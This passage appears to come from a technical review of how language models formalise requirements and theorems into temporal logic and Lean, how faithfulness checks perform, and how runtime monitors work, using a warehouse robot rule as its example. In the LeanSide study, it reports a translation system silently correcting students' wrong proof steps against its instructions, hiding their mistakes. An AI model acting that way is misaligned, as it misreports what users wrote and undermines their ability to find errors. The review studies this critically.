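One of the two requirements allows operators to override a system manually except under two named conditions. The models translated it correctly in 17% of attempts. A typical answer from GPT 5-mini required that whenever the system is in the relevant mode and neither condition applies, the override is permitted at the next moment. This omits the ban on overrides under the two conditions, which was the point of the requirement, because an if-then formula is true whenever its "if" part is false.

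GPT-4o's "unless" formula has the same shape, with the exceptions moved into the "if" part. The move is defensible there because the requirement imposes a duty and the exceptions lift it. But an exception to a permission creates a ban, which the translator has to write separately. If the manager had said "the robot may move, except when someone is in the aisle", G(clear → may move) would look like a fair translation but wouldn't forbid the robot from moving when someone is in the aisle.

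The other troublesome requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else could listen. The models succeeded in 27% of attempts, and usually formalised only the rule for the speaker or only the rule for the listeners. Newcomb and Ochoa had expected longer, more intricate requirements to be the hardest, but the models handled several of those well because the wording already followed the order of an LTL formula. All six models were right every time on a requirement to retry a failed connection until one of several things happens.

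The most common fault across all the wrong formulas was a missing part of the requirement (32 cases), followed by badly formed basic facts (29), formulas that allowed some forbidden behaviour (23) and missing temporal operators (18).

### Comparing several candidate formulas

When models produce different formulas for the same text, the differences can point to a mistake or an ambiguity. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) builds a translation method on this idea. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 each write two candidates, one at a low randomness setting and one at a high one. Software converts the candidates into automata and extracts short traces that one candidate accepts and the others reject, or the reverse. If the candidates for the aisle sentence included both strong and weak formulas, this step would produce the trace in which the person never leaves. Kimi then judges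 whether the text allows each trace, and the models use that feedback to revise their formulas. The process stops when enough candidates are stable and close in meaning.

The measured benefit is modest, however. Saha and colleagues tested the method on robot instructions from earlier research, after removing faulty items, and it got 87.8% right. The same models with ordinary prompting and five examples averaged 86.2%. On a synthetic set, the method scored 75.8%, slightly below ordinary prompting. When the researchers also removed sentences with ambiguous timing, the method scored 100% and ordinary prompting 97.4%, so most of the improvement on that set came from dropping those sentences. A typical one was an instruction to go first to one place, then to another and stay there. The reference formula allowed the robot to visit the second place before the first, although the word "first" suggests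 otherwise.

The researchers also applied the method to 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words. Candidates from different models initially agreed in meaning for only 25% of these sections, compared with 87% of the robot instructions. One section, which has nearly the same form as the manager's sentence, requires drivers to pull over when an emergency vehicle approaches with lights and siren and to remain stopped until it has passed, unless an officer directs otherwise. The final formula uses weak until, written as "stopped until passed, or stopped forever", so a driver who waits for a vehicle that never passes still satisfies the formula.

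Another part of that formula translates "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" as "eventually", which allows a driver to ignore the ambulance and pull over an hour later. The evaluation could not have exposed this gap, because for each law, human raters looked at one of the shortest traces that the formula forbids and judged whether the law forbids it too. They agreed that it does for 89 of 106 formulas (84%). This check can catch a formula that is too strict, but a formula that is too loose still passes if what it forbids is illegal.

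Saha and colleagues found that the most common limitation was in the list of basic facts. For example, a law against aggressive driving names several kinds of behaviour, such as speeding and following too closely. The formula forbids "aggressive driving" without naming them, so whoever supplies the grounding has to decide what it includes.

In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) have a language model write candidate translations of a requirement in restricted English, such as FRET's, instead of logic. In FRET, "upon" refers to the moment a condition first becomes true and "whenever" covers every moment it is true, so the model has to offer both if the text says only "when". The user then accepts or rejects short traces, each chosen to eliminate about half the remaining candidates. With 16 candidates, this would take about four answers, whereas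 comparing them in pairs could take 15. On five sets of safety-critical requirements, the method was 1.57 times as accurate as earlier ones.

Mendoza and colleagues argue that inspecting a formula can be as hard as writing it. Greenman and colleagues' results suggest that reading is somewhat easier, but their students also confused strong and weak "until" when judging traces. Those students had the formula in front of them, whereas the manager would see only the robot, the person and the aisle.

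### Ambiguous sentences with one official answer

Small models that run on a company's own computers depend more on help. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) supports them with a grammar that blocks badly formed output, software that looks up similar solved examples for each sentence, and error messages from a program that parses the formula. On 70 sentences, this raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 69% to 79%. A solver also checks whether the requirements contradict each other. In one trial it flagged a conflict that arose partly because the model had mistranslated "no request shall be granted" into a formula that forbids requests altogether.

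On a separate set of 36 difficult sentences, the same model got 50% right when only the official answer counted, and 64% when Andresel and colleagues also accepted other plausible readings. One sentence begins "Whenever a and b do not hold". The official formula applies when at least one of the two is false, but the model's applies only when both are false, which is how many English speakers would read the sentence. When the researchers left a near-copy of the sentence among the solved examples, the model gave the official answer. When they changed the formula stored with that example, the model's answer changed to match. A company could use this to enforce its own conventions, for instance by storing the weak aisle formula as the answer for "stop until" rules, but an error in a stored formula would also carry over to similar sentences.

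### Current frontier models and why the rates do not line up

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models translate English into linear temporal logic (LTL). They generated 1,475 formulas, used fixed rules to turn each into stilted English, and had three smaller language models paraphrase the result, which gave 5,900 sentences in total. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% of the sentences correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 67%. These are the newest large models in a published test of this kind, though stronger ones have come out since. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less.

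The test sentences were also part of the problem here. The researchers inspected paraphrases that every model had translated wrongly and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised average success by about 10 percentage points. Many of the original paraphrases, then, probably no longer meant the same thing as their formulas. When the researchers reworded the tasks as instructions to a robot moving between coloured regions, Opus 4.7 got 48% right.

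| Source | Test sentences | Model and help | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues | 112 spacecraft requirements | GPT-4o, no examples | 44% |
| Ma and colleagues | the same | GPT-4o, stepwise tree | 88% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 requirements from project documents | GPT 5.2, two examples | 83% |
| Saha and colleagues | robot instructions, ambiguous ones removed or reworded | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, trace feedback | 96% |
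| Andresel and colleagues | 36 difficult sentences | Qwen2.5-14B, retrieved examples | 50% or 64% |
| Bayat and colleagues | 5,900 sentences from generated formulas | Claude Opus 4.7, a few examples | 69% |

These percentages do not rank the models, because the test sets and scoring differ. Without examples, GPT-4o got 44% of the spacecraft requirements right but only 8% of the test set in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), where the paper's own specialised system reached 28%. With the stepwise tree, GPT-4o scored about 95% on the short, regular sentences of older academic benchmarks. Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any formula that fitted the requirement, whereas Bayat and colleagues required equivalence to one reference formula. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), found that models write well-formed LTL more than 90% of the time, but found no study in which they got the meaning wrong less than 10%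 of the time on open-ended tasks.

We can't conclude that GPT 5.2 is better than the researchers because its error rate was 17% and theirs was 28%. The researchers translated short sentences about named lights, while the model translated requirements from real documents and had to choose the basic facts itself. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a common test because it takes some of its material from Greenman and colleagues. It found that models handled the grammar of LTL better than its meaning and improved substantially when they could write each formula as Python code. But the material from Greenman and colleagues has been public since 2022, so the models may have seen it in training.

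People and models make some of the same kinds of error. Both omit temporal operators or attach them to the wrong part of a sentence. On 56 security requirements, Danso and colleagues found that wrongly scoped temporal operators were the main source of model errors. These resemble the human answers that left out "always" or placed a condition at the wrong moment. Models also dropped whole clauses and combined several conditions into one basic fact. People might do the same with longer requirements, since a sentence about three lights has few clauses to drop and already gives them the basic facts.

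"Until" is a special case because some benchmarks use a convention that doesn't fit the aisle sentence. Bayat and colleagues give a worked example that translates "prop_1 holds until prop_2 occurs" with strong until, and Ma and colleagues list a benchmark sentence, also translated with strong until, about a light that must remain red until it turns yellow. That may suit a traffic light, which an engineer can program to change. In the warehouse, a model that applied the same convention would write the formula that a robot can violate by waiting patiently, and a benchmark that followed it would mark the weak version wrong. Bayat and colleagues' system asks the user to confirm an English rendering of the formula before it constructs a controller. But its rules translate strong until as "until", so the manager would see much the same sentence as before and probably approve it.

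## Automatic checks on whether a formal statement matches its text

A manager who reads a formula back in English can still approve the wrong one, so it would help to have software compare the formula with the original sentence first. Most research on such checks deals with mathematics, where language models translate textbook theorems into Lean, a formal language with software that checks proofs. Lean's compiler first checks the statement. Every name must exist in Lean's library, and every operation must suit its objects, so the compiler rejects a statement that adds a number to a set. It accepts a placeholder in place of the proof, and translators usually leave one there.

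Compiling a formal statement shows that it is well formed, and proving it shows that it is true, but neither check compares it with the original text, so it may not be the statement in the textbook. The same problem occurs in temporal logic, where an LTL parser accepts the strong aisle formula, the weak one and the one that lacks "always".

### Three versions of one theorem

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem, which in words is "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included.) They give three Lean translations, all of which compile. In ordinary notation, with K for the set and f for the function, they are:

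| Version | Assumptions | Conclusion | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | K is compact and not empty, f is continuous on K | there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | the intended theorem |
| B | K is compact, f is continuous on K | same as A | false when K is empty |
| C | same as A | for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | true but trivial |

In version C, x may depend on y, so one can always choose x = y. This leaves only f(y) ≤ f(y), which holds for any function on any set. A prover would finish C almost at once, and a project that treated a finished proof as a sign of a good translation would accept C as a correct statement of the extreme value theorem.

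Version B is the more literal translation, since the English sentence also doesn't say that the set must be non-empty, which mathematicians take for granted. Mohammad and Sheikh compare a translation with what competent mathematicians would accept as the meaning of the text, so the version that adds the condition is the faithful one here. Someone who adds a stopping delay to the aisle rule is similarly supplying something the text leaves unstated.

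In a pilot study of 400 outputs from a leading translation system, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of its formalizations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning of the original text in at least one way.

### When the source itself is wrong

Proof search would expose version B, because the empty set is a counterexample, but it would not expose version C. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, base a classification of failures on this difference:

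- Error induction: the source is correct, but the formal statement is false, as in version B.
- Silent correction: the source is incorrect, but the formal statement is true.
- Semantic drift: the formal statement is true or false just as the source is, but it means something else, as in version C.

If somebody knows whether the source was correct, software can detect error induction and silent correction, but not drift, by trying to prove or refute the formal statement. Cornish and colleagues describe an imaginary translator that turns every correct sentence into 0 = 0 and every incorrect one into 0 = 1. This translator never induces or corrects an error, but its output is useless.

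The measurements used 12,784 steps from 1,179 error-free solutions to mathematics problems. A language model changed each step slightly to make it false, and in a second run a set of fixed rules did this instead. The systems under test then translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. One step relies on 3ˣ = 5, and its false version replaces 45 with 51. Kimina, a model trained for this kind of translation, declared x a real number when translating the original but a natural number when translating the false version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

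All four models trained specially for translation often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of the four on correct steps, did so most often on the three harder sets of problems. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did it much less often. Cornish and colleagues think the specialised models probably do this because their training aimed at correct Lean proofs.

Silent correction is especially unhelpful to people who use a translation to find their own mistakes. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested a system that lets students write linear algebra proofs in ordinary language. It translates each step into Lean, tries to prove it, and shows the student an English rendering of the Lean version, with a green mark if the proof succeeded. Experts compared the steps from 23 study sessions with their translations. The system had unfaithfully translated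 2% of the correct steps (18 of 1,038) but 19% of the incorrect ones (22 of 117).

In 12 of those 22, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose (which swaps a matrix's rows and columns). This left matrices with incompatible dimensions, whose product Lean will not compile. When the compiler returned an error, the system repaired the statement, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning even when that meaning was wrong. The combined rate for correct and incorrect steps is only 3.5%, which looks reassuring unless the two are separated.

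In 11 revisions, some students still found their mistake by noticing that the rendering differed from what they had written. In three cases, students missed an unfaithful translation, usually because the step was green and they were looking at steps with error messages.

A requirement is neither true nor false, so engineers can't test for error induction in quite the same way, but they can run a similar repair loop. Suppose the manager demands that the robot stop the instant someone enters, which no controller can guarantee. A translator that revises the formula until software finds a workable controller might add a delay or drop the demand, and the manager would never learn that the original demand was impossible.

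### The compiler

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) used 227 university-level statements to measure how often translations compile without matching the original text. They built an agent on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and revise its drafts after compiler errors. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7% of the total. Three human reviewers examined the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges, and a majority confirmed that 54 were mistranslations. Compiler feedback accounted for most of the agent's gain in compilation rate, but nearly half of that gain came from translations the judges rejected.

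Compilers also reject many statements with the right meaning. In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) had DeepSeek V4-Pro translate 186 textbook exercises, both in a single attempt and with up to three revisions after compiler errors. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each result matched a reference translation, or would match once its compiler errors were fixed.

| Outcome | Single attempt | With compiler feedback |
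| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiles, right meaning | 95 | 131 |
| Compiles, wrong meaning | 16 | 10 |
| Does not compile, right meaning | 61 | 41 |
| Does not compile, wrong meaning | 14 | 4 |

Of the 91 failures in the single attempts, the compiler caught 75 and the judge caught 30, with only 14 in common.

The count fell from 16 to 10 because 14 of the 16 came out right in the second run and eight others were added. Dai, Yan and Lin describe the eight as newly created errors, but the feedback can hardly have caused most of them. A statement that compiles at once produces no error message, so feedback cannot explain the 14 improvements, or the three of the eight that had been right before. Those changes probably come from different first drafts or an inconsistent judge. Four more of the eight already had the wrong meaning and only began to compile in the second run. These four are now harder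 to find, because a compiler error would at least have made somebody look at them. Only one statement went from the right meaning to the wrong one after failing to compile.

### Comparison with a reference

If an expert has written a reference translation, software can compare the two, provided it can tell when statements that look different amount to the same thing. For LTL formulas, a solver can usually do this. Theorems are more awkward. Two statements are logically equivalent if each implies the other, and any two true theorems pass that test, because one can prove either of them without using the other. By this standard, version C is equivalent to the extreme value theorem. (Mohammad and Sheikh define faithfulness as provable equivalence, so their own definition would admit C.)

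*StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower test called BEq. Lean must derive each statement from the other with a restricted set of proof methods, and each proof must use the statement it starts from. This avoids many accidental matches but misses genuine ones. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of BEq on 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted. It certified 113 pairs (62%) overall, but only 67 of the 137 pairs whose wording in Lean differed. Most of the rest were probably equivalent too, because human reviewers confirmed about 96% of the translations that the judges accepted. Wu and colleagues' best model scored 40.5% on one benchmark under BEq, and its true accuracy may well be higher.

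Software can also compare the structure of two statements without proving anything. This takes less computation but gives lower scores to harmless rewording. One such measure gave a similarity of 0.143 out of 1 to translations that differed mainly in their notation for the same type of function. By this measure, DeepSeek's accuracy stayed at 44.1% after compiler feedback, whereas it rose from 51.1% to 70.4% when Opus 4.7 judged the translations.

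Sometimes the reference is wrong. Dai, Yan and Lin found two such cases among their 186 exercises. One exercise asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is not an integer. In the reference, every term of the sum is 1/(n+2), so the n terms add up to n/(n+2) instead. The reference theorem is also false for n = 0, where the sum is 0, an integer. DeepSeek wrote the correct sum, and the judge marked it wrong because it did not match the reference.

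The other exercise is to prove that a polynomial p is a zero divisor exactly when b·p = 0 for some nonzero constant b. A zero divisor is a polynomial that gives 0 when multiplied by some nonzero polynomial. The reference replaces "p is a zero divisor" with "p divides 0", which is true of every polynomial because p·0 = 0. The statement therefore means that every polynomial has such a b, which is false for p = 1.

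Two of the 186 references are wrong, or about 1%, so a benchmark like this cannot measure error rates below that until somebody corrects it. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) left two widely used benchmarks, MiniF2F and ProofNet, out of its training data because earlier studies had found substantial mismatches between the benchmarks' texts and formal statements. The spacecraft formula with strong "until" in place of "unless" may be a similar case outside mathematics.

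### Language models as judges

A language model can compare the text with the formal statement directly, without a reference. Wang and colleagues wanted such judges to explain what was wrong as well. They reviewed about 2,000 mistranslations and drew up 28 types of error in three groups:

- Semantic errors change the mathematical content, for instance through a wrong quantifier or a confusion between an upper bound and a maximum that a function actually reaches.
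- Constraint errors change the conditions under which the statement holds, for instance through a missing limit on a variable or a sum that starts at the wrong number.
- Implementation errors come from differences between Lean and ordinary notation. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 = 0 and division drops the remainder.

A reviewer who knows mathematics but not Lean could easily approve a statement with an implementation error, because the statement looks exactly like the textbook version. A reviewer could similarly miss the error in the drone monitor, which counts time steps where the requirement uses seconds.

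Wang and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4 insert errors of each type into correct translations, and tested how well various models could find them. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's rejections that are right with the share of errors it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The results look better than they are because about three quarters of the test items contained an error, so a model that rejects everything scores 0.86. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected nearly everything and got that score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best general-purpose model, reached 0.88. It scored only 0.48 at naming the type of error, while a small model trained on the taxonomy scored 0.71.

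Naturally occurring errors were harder to judge. Sonnet 4.6 found 85% of the inserted errors but 49% of the real mistranslations in a separate collection. GPT-5.2 found 87% of the real mistranslations, though 45% of its warnings were false.

Mohammad and Sheikh compared a judge with several other checks on about 2,000 translations, more than half of which they had altered by fixed rules. The table shows the share of altered translations each check detected while wrongly flagging 2% to 3% of the faithful ones. The last column includes additional kinds of error.

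| Check | Changed quantifiers | Changed assumptions | Changed types | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler | 7% | 5% | 31% | 11% |
| Proof search | 46% | 62% | 18% | 41% |
| Translation back into English | 66% | 61% | 40% | 59% |
| Language-model judge | 74% | 67% | 42% | 63% |
| Probes | 94% | 93% | 66% | 90% |

(The paper's abstract gives the 41% to the compiler, but its detailed results give it to proof search.)

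In Mohammad and Sheikh's own method, a language model writes probes, which are statements that should or should not follow from the original text, and Lean tests whether they follow from the translation. For example, the original text might say that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. If the translation drops "closed", the claim is false, because 1/x is continuous but not uniformly continuous on the open interval from 0 to 1.

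Probes missed a translation that replaced groups with monoids, which are similar structures whose elements need not have inverses. The original theorem is that a structure-preserving map between groups never sends two elements to the same place if it sends only the neutral element to the neutral element. This is false for monoids. For example, one such map sends 0 to "none" and every positive whole number to "some", where numbers combine by addition and two labels combine to "some" if at least one of them is "some". Only 0 goes to the neutral element "none", but 1 and 2 both go to "some". The replacement therefore changed the theorem's meaning, and a better probe could have found it, although Mohammad and Sheikh treat it as a difference of convention that no proof could reveal.

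Zhang and colleagues used two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges alongside the compiler. On 59 real translations by a separate system, the combined check agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times (92%), while pairs of reviewers agreed with each other on 76% to 91%. The second judge added little, because Gemini accepted 98.7% of what GPT-5.2 accepted, and different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

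These judges rarely accepted a bad translation, but about a fifth of those they rejected were fine. Such false alarms matter more as translators improve. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and the same share by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single attempts. A closer review of the 54 translations it rejected from the two newer models found only four real errors. Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly grading its own work. However, GPT-5.2 gave different grades to the two translations in each of nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent, so it was at least inconsistent.

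A single verdict on a whole statement also doesn't locate the error. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, therefore built a benchmark of 460 items with 4,982 links between phrases in the text and parts of the formal statement, each with its own verdict. A judge that could assess such links reliably could point to the word "until" in the aisle rule.

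### Tests

People can usually write down a few inputs to a program and the correct output for each. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, uses these input-output pairs (i, o) as tests to evaluate a specification before anyone has written the program.

- A specification is sound with respect to the tests if it accepts every pair (i, o).
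- Its completeness is the share of pairs (i, o′) that it rejects, where o′ is a wrong output that software makes by altering o, for instance by dropping an element from a list.

On the tested inputs, an unsound specification is too strict, and one with low completeness is too loose.

Experts had labelled the earlier specification for the common elements of two lists strong, although an empty list satisfies it. The specification requires that every element of the result appear in both lists and that no element appear twice. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right output is [4, 5], which meets both conditions, so the specification is sound on this test. It rejects the altered output [6], because 6 is not in the second list. But it accepts [4] and [5], and its completeness is only 0.6.

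The specification doesn't require the result to include every shared element. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" in the first condition fixes this.

Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and its scores mostly agreed with the experts' labels. It also found at least two more specifications that were labeled "strong" but were too weak. One, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so it would accept a million for most lists.

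The tests contained errors. In one, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed. A high completeness score also depends on which wrong outputs the software produces. Lahiri later noted that these should resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make, which random alterations may not.

Existing code may have bugs, so its outputs may not be the right ones to check a translation against. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a method that ranks candidate translations partly by whether they hold when the code runs. This suits documentation of code that works. But someone looking for bugs may need the translation that fails, and ranking another one above it would hide the bug, much as silent correction does.

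The three earlier traces for the aisle rule can serve as tests. Suppose the manager accepts the two in which the robot waits and rejects the one in which it drives on. The strong formula is then unsound, because it rejects the trace in which the robot waits for someone who never leaves. The weak formula without "always" is sound but has a completeness of 0. The weak formula with "always" classifies all three traces correctly. It would still do so if "clear" meant only that the first person had left, because none of the traces includes a second worker.

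## From formula to running monitor

The three traces used to test the aisle formulas are complete, because the last state of each repeats forever. A monitor never has a complete trace, because it reads events one at a time while the robot works, and after each event the run could still continue in many ways.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, handle this with three verdicts. For a formula φ and the part of the run observed so far, the verdict is:

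- true, if every infinite continuation satisfies φ
- false, if no infinite continuation satisfies φ
- unknown, written "?", in all other cases

"Always red" becomes false as soon as the red light goes off, but it can never become true, because the light could still go off later. "Eventually blue" becomes true when blue comes on and can never become false.

### Building the monitor

Bauer and colleagues also gave a procedure for generating the monitor, which *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) breaks into steps. Software carries out all of them:

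1. Translate φ into a Büchi automaton, a kind of automaton that reads infinite traces. Some of its states count as accepting, and it accepts a trace if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often.
2. For each state, check whether the automaton accepts any infinite trace at all when it starts from there.
3. Drop the original accepting states and mark the states that passed this check instead. The automaton now reads finite runs, and accepts those that can still continue into a trace that satisfies φ.
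4. Make the automaton deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one next state.
5. Do the same for "not φ" and run the two automata side by side. The verdict is false once φ is out of reach, true once "not φ" is out of reach, and "?" while both are possible.

The result is a Moore machine, a state machine with an output attached to each state. A verdict of true or false is final, and *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) notes that the smallest version of the machine has at most one state for each of these two verdicts. In *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022), a monitor generated in a similar way took about 0.001 milliseconds per event, regardless of the length of the run.

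A monitor can instead rewrite the formula after each event into what the rest of the run must still satisfy. This method is called formula progression, and Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor analyse it in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026). When someone enters the aisle and the robot stops, the strong aisle formula becomes "stopped until clear, and the original formula from now on". When the aisle clears, only the original formula remains.

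### One machine for both aisle formulas

The monitor for the aisle rule needs three states. It is in "idle" when the robot has no pending obligation to stop, and in "waiting" when someone has entered and the aisle has not been clear since. A final state records a violation.

| State | Event | Next state | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| idle | nobody enters | idle | ? |
| idle | someone enters, robot stopped | waiting | ? |
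| idle | someone enters, robot moving | violated | false |
| waiting | aisle clear | idle | ? |
| waiting | aisle not clear, robot stopped | waiting | ? |
| waiting | aisle not clear, robot moving | violated | false |
| violated | anything | violated | false |

(The rows for an entry assume that the aisle is not clear at that moment. If the data show an entry and a clear aisle at once, the machine stays idle.)

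This table is the same for strong and weak until. Their Büchi automata differ only in their accepting states, which are "idle" and "waiting" for the weak formula and only "idle" for the strong one. A trace that stays in "waiting" forever therefore satisfies the weak formula and violates the strong one.

The second step of the construction removes this difference. It checks whether "waiting" has any satisfying continuation. Under both formulas it does, because the person may still leave, so "waiting" passes either way. The third step then discards the old marks. A violation also remains possible from "idle" and "waiting", since somebody could walk in later and the robot could drive on, so neither monitor ever reports true.

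A better generator could not avoid this. Amjad and colleagues define the safety closure of a property as the set of infinite traces that no finite observation can show to violate it. The safety closure of the strong aisle formula is the weak aisle formula, so a monitor for the strong formula in effect checks the weak one.

This is mostly good news for the manager, because a translator who picked the wrong "until" hasn't harmed the monitor. But testing the monitor won't reveal the mistake, and the mistake may matter later if somebody trains the robot on the same formula.

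A missing "always" does show up. The following table gives the verdicts after each of the four events in the earlier traces.

| What happens | Strong or weak until | Weak until, no "always" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person leaves | ?, ?, ?, ? | true, true, true, true |
| The person never leaves | ?, ?, ?, ? | true, true, true, true |
| The robot drives on | ?, false, false, false | true, true, true, true |

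Without "always", the formula covers only the first moment. Nobody enters at that moment, so the monitor reports true and never checks anything again. An engineer who sees a final verdict of true one second after start-up has good reason to check the formula.

### Formulas that no finite run can settle

The strong aisle formula amounts to two demands joined together:

- G(enters → (stopped W clear)), which is the weak formula
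- G(enters → F(clear)), which requires the aisle to become clear at some point after every entry

The second has the same form as G(request → F(acknowledge)), Amjad and colleagues' example of a formula that no monitor can decide. After any finite run, acknowledgements could follow at every later moment, which would satisfy the formula, or requests could keep coming and never be acknowledged, which would violate it. The verdict is therefore "?" after every event of every possible run, and this is the only part of the strong formula that its monitor cannot check.

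Researchers call a formula monitorable if a monitor for it can be useful, but they disagree about how useful it has to be. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) orders the definitions by what each one guarantees. The main levels, applied to the examples here, are as follows.

| Guarantee | Weak aisle formula | Strong aisle formula | Request and acknowledge |
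| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one finite run gets a verdict | yes | yes | no |
| Every finite run can still continue to a verdict | yes | yes | no |
| Every violation gets a verdict, or every satisfaction does | yes | no | no |
| Every run gets a verdict | no | no | no |

Bauer and colleagues define monitorability by the guarantee in the second row, so the strong aisle formula counts as monitorable even though its monitor misses one of the two ways to violate the formula.

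Aceto and colleagues also found serious errors in frequently cited definitions. Their main example is a 2012 paper in which Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier called a property monitorable if the monitor never gives the same verdict to a finite run that satisfies the property and one that doesn't. They claimed that the monitorable properties are those whose violations always show after finite time, those whose satisfactions always do, or all properties of either kind, depending on which verdicts the monitor may use.

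The property "success happens infinitely often" is a counterexample to the claim. No finite run contains infinitely many successes, so no finite run satisfies the property and there are no pairs of runs to compare. The property therefore passes the test automatically, even though no finite run can show whether it holds.

Another problem is that "monitorable" has two definitions. Pnueli and Zaks defined when a property is monitorable after a particular finite run. Later authors extended this to whole properties, some requiring it to hold after every finite run and others after at least one. Take the property "success comes before any failure, or recovery happens infinitely often". If success comes first, a monitor can report true, but if a failure comes first, it can never report a verdict. The property is therefore monitorable under the second definition but not the first, so an engineer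 who reads that a tool accepts only monitorable formulas needs to find out which definition it uses.

Amjad and colleagues checked all their definitions and proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle, which should prevent errors like the one in the 2012 paper. They agree with Aceto and colleagues that the 2012 paper's claim is false. They also correct Bauer and colleagues, who had claimed that nobody could define the three verdicts by working upwards from the parts of a formula. The parts' verdicts alone are indeed not enough to determine the verdict for the whole formula. Before the first event, "eventually a" and "eventually not a" are both unknown, but "eventually a, or eventually not a" is already true, because either a or not a must hold at the next moment. "Eventually b, or eventually not c" also joins two unknowns, but it is unknown. Amjad and colleagues therefore record, for each part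 of the formula, the set of runs that settle it.

### Noticing the person who never leaves

The difference between strong and weak until reappears if the formula has a deadline. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) study logics that can express deadlines, including metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time intervals to the operators of LTL. They prove that a monitor can catch every violation of an MTL formula if each "until" without a time limit is inside an odd number of negations. The "until" in the strong aisle formula is inside an even number, because the "always" in front contributes two ("always x" means that "not x" never happens), so the formula does not meet this condition. Adding a time limit exempts the "until" from the condition, and a monitor for "stopped until clear, within ten minutes" reports false after ten minutes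 if the aisle is still not clear.

That verdict would wrongly put the robot at fault, so the people who receive it should probably treat it as a call for help. It would still alert them to a worker who has collapsed between the shelves, which neither of the original formulas can do.

Amara and colleagues have already had to repair this new theory. They found that the MTL syntax in their 2025 paper was incomplete because it could not express the negation of an "until", so they replaced the program that translated MTL into their own logic. The main result that the old program supported still holds.

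A monitor can also give provisional verdicts. Amjad and colleagues describe a scheme by Bauer and colleagues that splits "?" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the run would satisfy the formula if it ended now. While someone is in the aisle and the robot waits, the strong formula is presumably false and the weak one presumably true. The two monitors now give different verdicts, but the strong one raises a provisional alarm whenever anyone enters the aisle, and the staff would soon learn to ignore it.

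Monitoring is simpler if the run really ends. Aceto and colleagues point out that every property of finite runs is monitorable when the monitor can observe the end. Suppose the warehouse switches the robot off each night and the monitor treats this as the end of the run. If a person is still in the aisle at that moment, the strong formula is false and the weak one is true.

### Faults in the generator

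All of this assumes that the generator works correctly. The step from formula to Büchi automaton is hard to program, and researchers test it by giving the same formula to several translators and looking for disagreements. This is called differential testing, and it has made generator faults the best measured of the losses between formula and running monitor. (The limits of finite observation need no measuring, because researchers can prove them.)

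Around 2000, Tauriainen and Heljanko tested four versions of Spin, a program that checks models of systems against LTL formulas (*Testing Spin's LTL Formula Conversion into Büchi Automata with Randomly Generated Input*). They generated random formulas of four to seven symbols and random models with 100 states. For each formula, they compared Spin's automaton with one from an independent reference program by finding the model states from which each could accept a run. When the results differed, they extracted a run that only one automaton accepted and used a much simpler algorithm to decide which automaton was wrong.

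| Spin version | Formulas with a disagreement | No usable automaton |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3.7 | 6,699 of 61,522 (10.9%) | 2,471 of 64,000 (3.9%) |
| 3.3.8 | 6,679 of 61,522 (10.9%) | 2,471 of 64,000 (3.9%) |
| 3.3.9 | 141 of 63,993 (0.2%) | 0 of 64,000 |
| 3.3.10 | 0 of 63,889 | 104 of 64,000 (0.2%) |

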